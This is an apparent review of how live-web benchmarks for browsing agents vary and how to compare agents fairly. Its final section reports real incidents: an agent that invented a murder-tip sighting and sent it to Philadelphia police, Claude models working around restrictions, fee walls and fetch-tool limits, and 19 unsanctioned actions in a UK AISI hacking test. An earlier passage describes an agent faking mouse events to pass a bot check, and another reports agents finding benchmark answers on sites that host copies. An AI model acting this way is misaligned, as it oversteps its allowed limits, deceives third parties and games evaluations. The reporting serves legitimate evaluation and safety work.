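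Content changes when a shop stops selling the shoes a task names or raises their price above the user's limit. A layout change, such as moving the search box behind an icon, leaves the shoes and their price the same, but the agent has to find the shoes in a different way.

Sites also treat visitors differently according to their IP address, region or account. In 2024, Pan and colleagues ran the same GPT-3.5 agent from three countries. It completed 16.5% of the 104 test tasks from the United States, 8.65% from the United Kingdom and 21.2% from Singapore. Chance could explain much of Singapore's lead over the United States, but the British result is too low for that. The agent also reached far fewer key nodes from the United Kingdom (23.6%) than from the United States (40.2%). Some sites may have sent British visitors to another version or shown them a consent banner. Teams in London and Singapore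 could therefore have published very different scores for the same agent.

The fifth source of variation is the judge. When Huang and colleagues used their model judge to score the same 77 EverydayBench outputs five times, the average ranged from 85.52% to 86.26%. Scores for a single output vary more. In a separate test on 50 outputs, the standard deviation between repeated scores averaged 1.4 points with the full method and 4.5 points with a judge that received only one general prompt.

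### Running the same agent again

*ComponentBench* (2026) measured how much results vary without the live web by running several models twice on the same 278 tasks with the same harness. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots, passed 52.5% of the tasks in each run, but about 48 tasks (17.3%) changed outcome, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes the same pattern in web agents and attributes the changes to the model's random choices, timeouts, slow pages and occasional server errors.

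The share of tasks that change outcome gives a rough idea of how much the total should move. If an agent passes task i with probability pᵢ, two runs disagree on it with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), while the variance of a single result is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). So if a share f of n tasks changes outcome, and the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the score is

SD = √(f / 2n).

With f at 17.3%, this is 1.7 points for a benchmark of 300 tasks. Two runs of an unchanged agent would differ by less than 4.7 points in 95% of cases, so a fall from 62% to 57% is only just outside that range.

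Repeated runs on live sites vary by similar amounts. Pan and colleagues ran each of six models three times on their 104 tasks, and the standard deviations of the success rates ranged from 1.1 to 4.0 points. The formula predicts 2.9 points for a test of that size, so most of the variation could have occurred even if no website had changed between runs. The variation was also too large to rank some of the models reliably. For example, DeepSeek-V2 led Mixtral by one point, but the standard deviations of their scores were 3.5 and 4.0 points.

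A more recent test found less variation. Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTrail*, tested whether agents can use a person's browsing history to find the right page, with 2,524 requests on 317 live websites. They repeated the evaluation three times with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, and no standard deviation exceeded 1.4 points. They had set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, and they conclude that the remaining variation mainly reflects the live web.

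That conclusion goes a little too far. Models can still give different outputs at temperature zero, and model judges scored the runs, so the 1.4 points include some noise from both. Before each round of evaluation, Yang and colleagues also exclude tasks that no longer work, so their figure covers short-term disturbances such as slow pages and rotating offers, but not the gradual loss of tasks.

The judge can account for a considerable share of the variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated environment, repeated whole runs three times and found standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When it kept the trajectories fixed and repeated only the judging, with slightly different agent settings, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. These estimates are rough, because with three runs the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from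 about half the measured value to about six times it.

### How fast do tasks expire?

Deng and colleagues published the original Mind2Web tasks in 2023, and two groups later checked them against the live sites to see how many had expired. About a year after publication, Pan and colleagues examined 780 of the tasks and found that 96 (12%) had completely expired. By the spring of 2025, Xue and colleagues had examined 650 and judged that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference trajectories.

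Pan and colleagues counted a task as expired if it no longer applied to the live site because the content or the service had changed. Xue and colleagues' 47% also includes tasks that an agent could still complete, but not by the recorded route. For example, if a bus company moves its timetable to another menu, an agent can still find it, but the recorded clicks no longer lead to it.

Their samples also differed. Pan and colleagues' had no tasks with specific dates or times, which are the most certain to expire, while Xue and colleagues drew theirs at random from the whole set. Xue and colleagues also checked the tasks later, so the websites had had almost twice as long to change.

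Pan and colleagues' maintenance records suggest that the two figures are compatible. Of the 18 tasks they deleted or re-annotated within three months, only seven had expired, and the route had changed for the other 11. If the original tasks aged in the same proportion, the 12% that expired after one year would imply that about 32% had either expired or changed route by then, and roughly half after two years. A ratio based on 18 tasks is very uncertain, but the result is close to 47%.

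The 47% figure matters most for tests that compare an agent's clicks with a recording. A test that judges only the outcome loses fewer tasks, though the loss still distorts comparisons over time. Let e be the share of tasks that have become impossible, and p the agent's success rate on the rest. If the tester counts impossible tasks as failures, the agent scores

p(1 − e).

If 12% of the tasks have expired, an agent that can do 60% of the remaining tasks scores 53% overall. An older agent that scored 55% a year earlier, when every task still worked, would look better. If both agents ran on the same day, the expired tasks would lower both scores without changing their order.

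Replacing expired tasks causes a similar but smaller problem. Xue and colleagues promise to replace each expired Online-Mind2Web task with one of similar difficulty, so the benchmark's scores from different years can be based on partly different tasks.

### The same work, judged a month later

An agent's finished work can also become outdated. EverydayBench checks claims against live pages, so Huang and colleagues could measure this effect. They had the same outputs for all 77 tasks judged three times. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days.

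The agent did nothing in that month, so its behaviour can't explain the fall of 7.6 points. The fall is also about ten times the range of the judge's scores when it graded the same outputs repeatedly. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to changes on the web, such as new prices, review counts and availability dates. Some of it may come from pages that failed to load on the day of judging.

They then tested whether agents themselves score lower as the web changes. They ran three agents in the Codex harness, repeated the runs 30 days later, and judged each set of outputs soon after its run. This time, scores did not decline systematically. The agents' ranking by average score stayed the same, as did their order in 299 of 342 task-level comparisons (87.4%).

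The difference between the two experiments makes sense. Old outputs tend to lose points because changes on the web are much more likely to make a correct claim false than a false claim correct. An agent that starts again reads the new prices, so it is about as likely to report them correctly as it was a month earlier.

An absolute score from a live test should include the dates of both the run and the judging. Judging a new agent's recent outputs alongside a rival's month-old ones would be unfair, because the delay alone could give the new agent a 7- or 8-point advantage. It is safer to compare scores that were each judged soon after the run, even if the runs were a month apart.

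The evidence on rankings is much weaker. Three agents can finish in only six different orders, so a random second ranking would have a one-in-six chance of matching the first. All three also ran in Codex, so a website change that caused problems for this harness would probably have affected them all. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a site starts blocking one company's browser but not another's.

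### When does a change affect the ranking?

Whether a change on the web disturbs a ranking depends on whether it affects all agents equally. The score S of agent a at time t can be written as

S(a, t) = s(a) + d(t) + i(a, t) + ε.

Here s(a) is the agent's usual score, d(t) is the effect of the web's current state on all agents, i(a, t) is the additional effect on this agent, and ε is the noise from the model and the judge. If agents a and b run at the same time, the difference between their scores is

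s(a) − s(b) + i(a, t) − i(b, t) + noise.

The shared effect d(t) cancels when agents are compared on the same day, so a sold-out bus or an expired task has little effect on the comparison. The individual effects remain, even after averaging several runs from that day. If a new calendar is harder to use for an agent that works from screenshots but not for one that reads the page's code, the second agent has an advantage in every run until the calendar changes again.

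These individual effects are hard to measure on live sites because content, layout and access rules can all change at once. To measure them separately, researchers need websites they can change on purpose.

### Six designs of the same website

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, built three websites modelled on Wikipedia, the BBC's news pages and an online shop, and gave each six designs. Versions 1 to 5 run from the early web to today's style, and version 6 is a simpler modern design. Early versions may have the search box at the bottom of the page or long articles without a table of contents. Version 5 has search icons and pop-up advertisements. Content and tasks are the same in every version, so only the design can explain a consistent difference in scores.

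The benchmark has 231 goals, or 1,386 tasks across the six versions. Ishmam and Marino set aside 128 goals for training and tested agents on the other 103, three times each. People completed about 97% of the tasks in every version. These are the success rates of two open models, with the oldest design on the left:

| Model and what it sees | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
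| Qwen-3 VL 8B, screenshots with numbered boxes | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3 12B, screenshots with numbered boxes | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |

With marked screenshots, Qwen's best and worst scores are 18.8 points apart. With HTML, the gap is only 7.4 points, and chance alone would probably produce a gap of 4 to 6. Ishmam and Marino attribute the difference to redesigns, which change a page's appearance more than its underlying code.

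The design also changes which model ranks first. Gemma is ahead on the three oldest designs and Qwen on the three newest, although the tasks, content and type of observation are the same. A redesign can therefore reverse a ranking even when both agents run on the same day.

Training can make an agent more dependent on one design. Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, scored 18.8% on version 5 before training on the benchmark. After training on version 1 alone, it scored 23.0% on version 1 but only 9.7% on version 5. When Ishmam and Marino instead trained it on versions 1 to 5, its score on version 6, which it had never seen, rose from 23.0% to 29.7%.

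Pan and colleagues saw something similar on real websites. MindAct, a model trained on the 2023 Mind2Web snapshots, chose the correct next step 44.3% of the time on the snapshots of 40 tasks, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4. On the live sites about a year later, GPT-4 did better, reaching 41.1% of the key nodes to MindAct's 25.5%. The two tests used different measures, and the live one also required the agents to recover from their own mistakes, so changes to the sites are only part of the explanation.

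TimeWarp's figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary site changes on current agents. Its site designs come from different eras of the web, while a real site usually changes a few elements at a time. The models it tested were also small, and even the best of them failed most of the tasks. Nobody has published the same experiment with a model that completes nearly all of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web.

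### Disturbing a page and swapping one control

*StressWeb*, which adds planned disturbances to its own sites, gives some detail on how agents respond when a page stops behaving as they expect. On undisturbed sites, agents took the same action at least twice in a row in 58.4% of runs. That share rose to about 96% under two settings that changed the meaning of page elements, but changes to the page's code raised it only to 61.7%. An agent that keeps clicking the same button uses up its steps, so a change to one control can make it fail a task it could otherwise have completed.

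*WebPageBench* can help identify which control causes the trouble, because its six mock sites can show the same task with different versions of a control. One task is to find a train from Moscow to St Petersburg on 4 October 2026. In the original version, the agent picks the date with one click in a pop-up calendar, while in the variant it has to type the date into a plain field in the right format. Both versions have the same instruction and conditions for success, and both controls send the same record to the site's event log, which a program checks to decide whether the agent succeeded.

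The benchmark has 152 tasks: 65 originals and 87 variants of 25 of those originals. Only one setting changes in 82 of the variants. Of these, 12 switch the page to a dark colour theme and 70 replace a working control such as a calendar, a search field or a guest counter. The remaining five variants change three controls at once.

For an agent in harness h and a control w, *WebPageBench* defines the effect of the change as

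Δ(h, w) = success rate on the original tasks − success rate on their variants.

A Δ of 10 points for the calendar would mean that the agent's task completion rate is 10 percentage points lower when the calendar looks different. Δ is similar to the individual effect i(a, t) in the formula for live scores, but it measures the effect of one known change.

No values of Δ are available yet. The public leaderboard gives each combination of model and harness one score for all 152 tasks, without separating originals from variants. Each combination also ran only once. Only 25 originals have variants, so one lucky or unlucky result changes the success rate on them by four percentage points, and even separate scores would need several runs.

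The variants also give hotel search extra weight on the leaderboard. It accounts for 8 of the 65 originals but 45 of all 152 tasks, because its date, city and guest controls come in so many versions. An agent that does badly on the hotel site therefore loses far more points than one that does badly on the document site, which has 11 originals but only 18 tasks in total.

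## How can a live comparison be made fair and repeatable?

A tester can't stop a shop from moving its search box, but can test both agents on the same version of the site and keep enough evidence for others to check the result. The protocol below compares two agents on read-only tasks. It combines practices from several studies, and most of its steps address problems that testers have already encountered.

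### A protocol for two agents

1. Fix the tasks and the rules before the first run. The rules should cover what counts as success and how to treat a blocked run, one that fails because the site refuses or challenges automated visitors. A tester who decides this afterwards can see which choice helps which agent.
2. Ask a person to try every task on the day, over the same kind of connection as the agents. Of the 100 public contest tasks on which Han tested his agent, 13 had reference answers that were out of date or used a different definition, and he couldn't reach 16 of the sites from his network. The decision to drop a task must not depend on which agent solved it. *Back to Basics* dropped blocked and outdated tasks by a rule of this kind, which cut WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536 and Online-Mind2Web from 300 to 280.
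3. Start both agents on a task at the same time, or one straight after the other in random order. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RMSWeb*, ran all their models within the same time window because scores can drift as sites change. Interleaving task by task is stricter, since a site can go down for an hour in the middle of a window.
4. Match the region, the browser settings and the state of any account. ESPN's home page, for example, may show or hide ice hockey depending on the visitor's location. Matching can't remove every difference. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026) cites a study of automated browsing in which results differed significantly even between identical set-ups.
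5. Set equal limits on steps and cost, and report what each agent used. An equal number of actions doesn't mean equal effort. In *Back to Basics*, every agent had the same action limit on Online-Mind2Web, but an agent with a separate planner made 108 model calls per task on average, compared with 73 for a single agent.
6. Repeat each pair of runs several times, preferably on different days, so that a lucky click or a slow afternoon has less influence.
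7. Store the screenshots with their times, the text of the pages, the actions and the final answer. Liu and colleagues reviewed runs that a judge working mainly from screenshots had wrongly failed. In about 42% of them, the screenshots didn't contain enough proof of success, but the page's code did.
8. Judge all the runs in the same way, without telling the judge which agent produced them. According to Akkil and colleagues, the makers of Browser Use had people review only the WebVoyager runs that an automatic judge had marked "failure" or "unknown". Such a review can raise the score but never lower it.
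9. Give the task set a dated version, and replace expired tasks only in a new version.

The fifth step can change which result looks better. On Princeton's leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better in the Browser Use harness than in SeeAct, but at a listed cost of $1,577 instead of $246. The leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page has carried a warning since October 2026 that some of its listed costs are exactly double the true figure. Even if only the Browser Use figure is doubled, that run still cost about three times as much as the SeeAct run for ten more completed tasks.

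### Keeping the tasks current

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, is published in fixed releases. Each release specifies the exact versions of the tasks, websites, code and system image, and corrections go into a new release. Scores are comparable only within the same release. *OS-Omni* (2026) similarly publishes its tasks in numbered waves of 300.

On the live web, a tester can archive the tasks but not the sites. *KNOWS*, the benchmark introduced in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), relies on 23 web addresses and on 20 tasks with answers taken from websites. Its developers promise to check these regularly by hand, replace any broken task with one of similar difficulty, and archive every earlier version. Readers can then see which tasks an old score was based on, though nobody can repeat the test under the old conditions. Running one older agent on both versions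 would roughly show how much the replacements changed the difficulty.

Replacing tasks also lets developers make a test easier. Akkil and colleagues found that the company Skyvern had changed a WebVoyager task from finding a five-star cookie recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars. The researchers would prefer to remove impossible tasks and recalculate all earlier scores, which requires published results for every task.

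### Why pairing helps

Suppose two agents attempt the same 300 tasks once each. Agent A solves 60% and agent B 55%:

| | B solves the task | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| A fails | 15 | 105 | 120 |
| Total | 165 | 135 | 300 |

The gap is 5 points. To decide whether chance could explain it, the tester needs its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary with another equally good set of tasks and another run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives one formula for independent samples and another for paired results. For pass-or-fail scores, the independent version is

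SE = √[(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / n]
= √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 300] ≈ 0.040.

This treats the results as if each agent had received its own random set of 300 tasks. The 95% interval for the gap is 5 ± 7.9 points, so B could well be the better agent.

The paired version uses the share of tasks that only A solved (a = 10%) and the share that only B solved (b = 5%):

SE = √[(a + b − (a − b)²) / n]
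= √[(0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) / 300] ≈ 0.022.

The interval is now 5 ± 4.3 points, which excludes zero. Pairing helps because the agents mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises both scores. Tasks that both solve or both fail add nothing to the gap. The evidence comes from the other 45 tasks, of which A wins 30 and loses 15. By the exact McNemar test, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.6% of the time if the agents were equally good.

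*Back to Basics* used the same test on its live-web results. One version of its agent solved 59.9% of the 536 WebVoyager tasks and another solved 65.5%. If the results were independent samples, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. With the paired test, that probability falls to 2.3%.

The paired calculation measures a difference between the agents only if the sites were in the same state for both. Suppose A ran in the morning and B in the afternoon, when a large travel site was down. If the outage caused 15 of B's failures on the 30 tasks that only A solved, the agents would otherwise have tied, each solving 15 tasks that the other failed. The formula doesn't account for the outage, and its smaller standard error makes the false result look more certain.

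### How many repeats?

The standard error in this example is only 2.2 points because the agents disagree on just 15% of the tasks. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's success rate. With a success rate of 60% and 300 tasks, this gives a standard error of 2.8 points, and the confidence interval around a 5-point gap then includes zero. Wang's main examples are tests of code and mathematics, so web agents may behave differently, but a tester shouldn't count on a standard error as low as 2.2 points.

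Repeated runs can recover some of the lost precision. In Wang's data, random variation between a model's answers usually contributes more to the variance of a paired difference than the choice of questions does. If it contributes half, averaging three runs of each agent lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 2.3 points, and the 5-point gap is again just clear of zero. Repeats reduce only the random part. If D is the variance due to the choice of tasks, R the random variance and K the number of runs, then

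SE = √[(D + R/K) / n].

Miller gives an example for a single model's score in which difficulty is spread evenly across the questions. Two runs cut the total variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. Further repeats could not cut it by more than two thirds.

The tester has to average the repeats for each task before calculating the standard error, because running 300 tasks three times doesn't give 900 independent results. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature just to reduce noise. A lower temperature changes the model's behaviour and can turn random variation, which repeats would average out, into fixed differences between tasks.

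Tasks on the same website also aren't independent. WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site, so an agent that can't operate one site's calendar may fail many tasks. Miller recommends treating related questions as a cluster. On one reading test with several questions per passage, this made the standard error three times as large. Clustering should matter less for Online-Mind2Web, which has only about two tasks per site.

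A study that compares more than two agents is more likely to find a gap by luck. Five agents form ten pairs, and at the 5% threshold each pair of equally good agents has a 5% chance of appearing different. *Back to Basics* raises its p-values to allow for this. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead extends the paired approach to several models in one statistical fit.

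### Counting blocked runs

A tester can count a blocked run as a failure, exclude it, or report it separately. Suppose agents C and D each attempt 300 tasks. Sites block C on 45 tasks and D on six of those 45. C solves 170 tasks and D solves 180, including nine on which C was blocked.

| Treatment of blocked runs | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 170/300 = 56.7% | 180/300 = 60.0% |
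| Exclude each agent's own blocked runs | 170/255 = 66.7% | 180/294 = 61.2% |
| Exclude the task for both agents | 170/255 = 66.7% | 171/255 = 67.1% |

D leads if blocked runs count as failures, and C leads if each agent's score leaves out its own blocked runs. But the second comparison is unfair to D, because its score still includes 39 tasks that C's leaves out. These tasks are hard, and D solves only nine of them. When both scores leave out the same 45 tasks, they are almost equal.

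Whether to count blocked runs as failures depends on the purpose of the test. They should count when the test is meant to help someone choose an agent to use, because that person cares that sites block C on 15% of the tasks. In a comparison of models, a block is a confound, so the tester should drop the task for both agents. In either case, the report should state how often sites blocked each agent (here 15% and 2%), so that readers can work out the result under the other method. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about requests that a model provider's filter rejects before the model responds, which look like model failures unless the tester logs them separately.

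Published WebVoyager scores rarely come with enough detail for a fair comparison. In Akkil and colleagues' table of 11 earlier results, three count blocked runs as failures, and the other eight come with no explanation of how blocked runs were counted. Browser Use removed 55 tasks as "impossible", although Akkil and colleagues consider many of them just difficult. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) is more open about what it leaves out. It excludes one task because Tripadvisor blocks automated visitors, and gives the task's identifier and the reason, so a reader can add it back as a failure.

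Deciding whether a run was blocked can also be difficult. In one run described in *ClawBench* (2026), an agent had to apply for a rental on the property site Zillow but met a bot check at every entry point. It sent the page artificial touch and mouse events, which had no effect, then switched to another rental site and submitted nothing. The judge failed the run because the agent had left Zillow. Excluding the run as blocked would leave the attempt to get past the check out of the results. But counting blocks as failures rewards agents that get past such checks, and Akkil and colleagues call it "both unrealistic and ethically problematic" to expect agents to do so.

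### Emergence WebVoyager

Akkil and colleagues put many of these rules into practice. Two annotators independently audited WebVoyager's 643 tasks, and the group identified 11 problems with the benchmark and how researchers had used it. About 15% of the tasks were too easy, often because the answer was a well-known fact. The revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks, 45 for search engines and 35 for each of the other 14 sites.

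Every task names the website the agent must use, and finding the answer elsewhere counts as a failure. More than 75 of the original tasks contained fixed dates that have now passed. Earlier testers moved these dates forward in different ways (one group added eight months). The choice of date affects the difficulty, since an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. In the new version, a script sets dates relative to the day of the run, so a hotel stay might be from 20 to 24 days ahead. Tasks also no longer depend on the time of day. For example, a search for locksmiths "open now" became a search for those open at 10 a.m.

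A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a site that the task requires. The tester may repeat a run only if something outside the agent clearly caused the failure, such as an outage or a limit on requests. Crashes and bugs in the agent count against it. These rules make scores less dependent on bot defences, but an agent that triggers more CAPTCHAs receives more human help, so testers should report the number of interventions beside the score.

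Each task has written criteria for success and failure, including acceptable variations of the answer. Human annotators agreed on 95.9% of their judgments. If each annotator passed about 69% of the runs, they would agree 57% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.90. Agreement was far higher than on the open-ended work in EverydayBench, mainly because these tasks have much clearer endpoints.

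Akkil and colleagues then tested OpenAI's Operator, which solved 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original WebVoyager. Operator's success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com, and its runs lasted between 29 seconds and almost 23 minutes.

The 18-point difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's figure was wrong. The new tasks were harder, the rules were stricter and the websites had changed. OpenAI had also removed an unknown number of tasks and had not explained how it judged the rest. Testing Operator on both versions in the same week would have shown how much the revision lowered the score. All five researchers list an affiliation with Emergence AI, which makes a rival agent, so an independent repeat would be useful. Because Operator is now an old system, the rules will stay useful longer than its score.

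### HAL turns to reliability

HAL, Princeton's leaderboard, has stopped adding new models while its team works on measuring reliability. Its newest entry for Online-Mind2Web is GPT-5 from August 2025.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, running each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data the tools returned. Their 12 measures cover consistency between runs, robustness to these disturbances, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety.

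For outcome consistency, they calculate the success rate p̂ of each task over its five runs and average

C = (2p̂ − 1)²

over all tasks. A task that the agent solves every time or never scores 1, and one that it solves in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An average success rate hides this difference. If one agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and another has an 80% chance on every task, both average 80%, but the second solves a given task five times in a row only 33% of the time.

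Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public results page, lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Failing consistently raises a model's reliability score, so the scores are hard to interpret without the accuracy. The least accurate model, for example, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, which is higher than that of most other models.

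The tracker now includes newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not the latest ones. The team also corrected its consistency formula, which had given zero to every task without a unanimous result. It stopped agents from finding the benchmark's answers, after some had gone straight to websites that host copies. Testers on the live web face the same risk with any published task set, and can reduce it by blocking such websites for all agents.

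This work supports repeated runs, but it doesn't replace the paused ranking. One of its two benchmarks simulates customer service, and the other mixes web research with files and code. Neither tests whether an agent can operate a wide range of live websites. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability* also urges the US standards institute to include reliability in its guidance on benchmarks.

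### Recorded pages and replicas

Matching is much easier with recorded websites than with live ones. A recording keeps a site's real content and appearance, so agents tested a year apart can see the same fares, but it lacks anything that nobody recorded. Ishmam and Marino considered the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and found it unsuitable for testing agents. An agent that opens an unarchived page gets an error, and the archive limits how fast visitors can load pages. A search for a bus from Leeds to Glasgow would work only if somebody had saved the results for that route and date.

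Recordings work better for research questions, where the agent mainly reads. BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, depends on what the live web returns that day. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, which Zhu and colleagues recommend for comparing models. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses replayable WebArena tasks as its baseline and live runs to show how agents behave under real variation.

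A replica also responds to actions that nobody recorded in advance. *WAREX* (2025) describes REAL as having 112 tasks on copies of popular sites, such as Omnizon for Amazon and Udriver for Uber. *StressWeb* rates REAL as realistic and repeatable but lacking a way to disrupt the sites on purpose. *OS-Omni* uses mock applications for 180 of its first 300 tasks, so agents can be tested on banking or travel bookings without real accounts.

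Replica websites lack the real company's stock, bot defences and unannounced redesigns. They also used to take a lot of work to build, but *Back to Basics* suggests that this is changing. With a coding agent writing the software, six part-time annotators helped build 65 linked websites in about a month, though writing the 369 tasks took another three months. The sites log every request and keep each agent's changes separate, so many agents can start from an identical state at the same time.

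### Generated sites

WebForge, by Yuan and colleagues, automates the whole process with four AI agents. The first plans a task and sets its difficulty on seven scales, such as navigation depth and how much reasoning the task requires. The second builds the website, using real data and images. The third adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. The fourth follows the planned solution in a real browser to check that it works within 50 actions. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed this check.

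Each site is a set of files that runs without a server. If a task involves filling a basket or submitting a form, the browser stores the changes, and the page produces a code that depends on what the agent did. The judge only has to compare this code, or the agent's answer, with the correct one. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, solved 75.9% of all tasks and 58.0% of the hardest. It is now an old model, but the pipeline can generate new tasks when agents master the current ones.

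Yuan and colleagues say that WebForge resolves the conflict between realism, repeatability and scale. The case for repeatability and scale is convincing, because every agent gets the same files and no person has to write the tasks. Realism is harder to establish, because the only pop-ups are the ones the designers thought to add, and no outside company changes its stock or decides which visitors to block. The final check may also remove tasks that are possible but too hard for the checking agent, which would make the benchmark easier than the sites it imitates.

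Synthetic sites can miss failures that appear on live ones. *Back to Basics* trained a small model on short exercises from its own synthetic sites, such as setting a filter, and tested it before and after:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions on unseen synthetic sites | 55.3% | 80.3% |
| Whole tasks on unseen synthetic sites | 38.7% | 39.2% |
| WebArena-Lite, a sandbox | 27.1% | 20.3% |
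| Online-Mind2Web, live sites | 17.9% | 8.6% |

The model had learned to stop too soon. Its median run on Online-Mind2Web fell from 100 steps to 14. Testing only on the synthetic sites would have shown a large improvement in single actions and no decline on whole tasks, even though the model's success rate on the live web had halved.

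## What has gone wrong when agents under test acted on real websites?

A live comparison needs many runs, and each run is another chance for the agent to take an unrequested action on a real site. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, all disclosed that agents had done this in their tests. The most serious cases happened in hacking tests. In a less serious case, the one most like the tests described so far, an agent trying out tasks on ordinary web pages sent a false tip to the police.

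### Four kinds of unintended action

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a number of unsanctioned actions by its Claude models, meaning actions that went beyond what the user or tester had allowed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have
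- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- getting around the limits of the tool that fetches web pages for the model.

These actions affect different people. Submitting a form affects whoever reads it, and taking data without paying may cost the site's owner money. Getting around the fetch tool's limits mainly breaks the tester's own rules.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organisations and left out details that could expose weaknesses in their systems. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires disclosure.

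Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The company is changing its training to make this less likely. Live benchmarks that count blocked runs as failures can reward the same behavior.

Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it disclosed in July and September. That is plausible, but a tester's records show only what the agent sent, not what the recipient did with it, so somebody had to ask the police whether a detective had acted on the false tip.

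Although the impact was small, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

### The false tip in Philadelphia

The agent that contacted the police used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Its task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", so it had to invent something to do on each page. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's rules told the agent never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The rules did not forbid submitting forms.

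During a test run on 18 July, an agent reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The page was part of a website that the city's police had launched to collect tips on such cases, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The agent filled in and submitted a form on the page. It wrote that it might have information about the case and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It named a street mentioned on the page and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The page contained no description of a suspect, so the model had made up both the sighting and the description.

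The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. According to Fortune, they found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never been forwarded to them. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers", and that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

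Persistence does not explain this case well, because nothing had blocked the agent and it could have chosen a harmless example task, such as finding the year of the murder. The tester's rules banned "destructive" submissions, but that didn't clearly cover the tip, since a tip deletes or damages nothing on the site. The model used this gap to make a false statement to the police.

Ordinary scoring would probably have missed the problem too. If the agent's invented task was to submit a tip, a judge such as WebJudge could reasonably have scored the submission as a success.

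The harm stayed small because a person or an automated system at the receiving end marked the tip as spam. Otherwise, an investigator might have spent hours looking for a witness who didn't exist.

Fortune reports a second case, in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping first. These were apparently the visa forms that Stan mentions. The agent seems to have been meant to stop, which would make the model's behaviour a larger part of the cause than in the Philadelphia case.

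### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in a hacking test

A week after the false tip, a far more serious incident began in London. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a "capture the flag" test, in which agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network. The institute was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, and tested seven models on them in 122 runs in total.

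The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. It had not forbidden the agents to use the internet for the attack itself or to deceive people.

In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts nine of those runs down to its own model, Claude Mythos 5:

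| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
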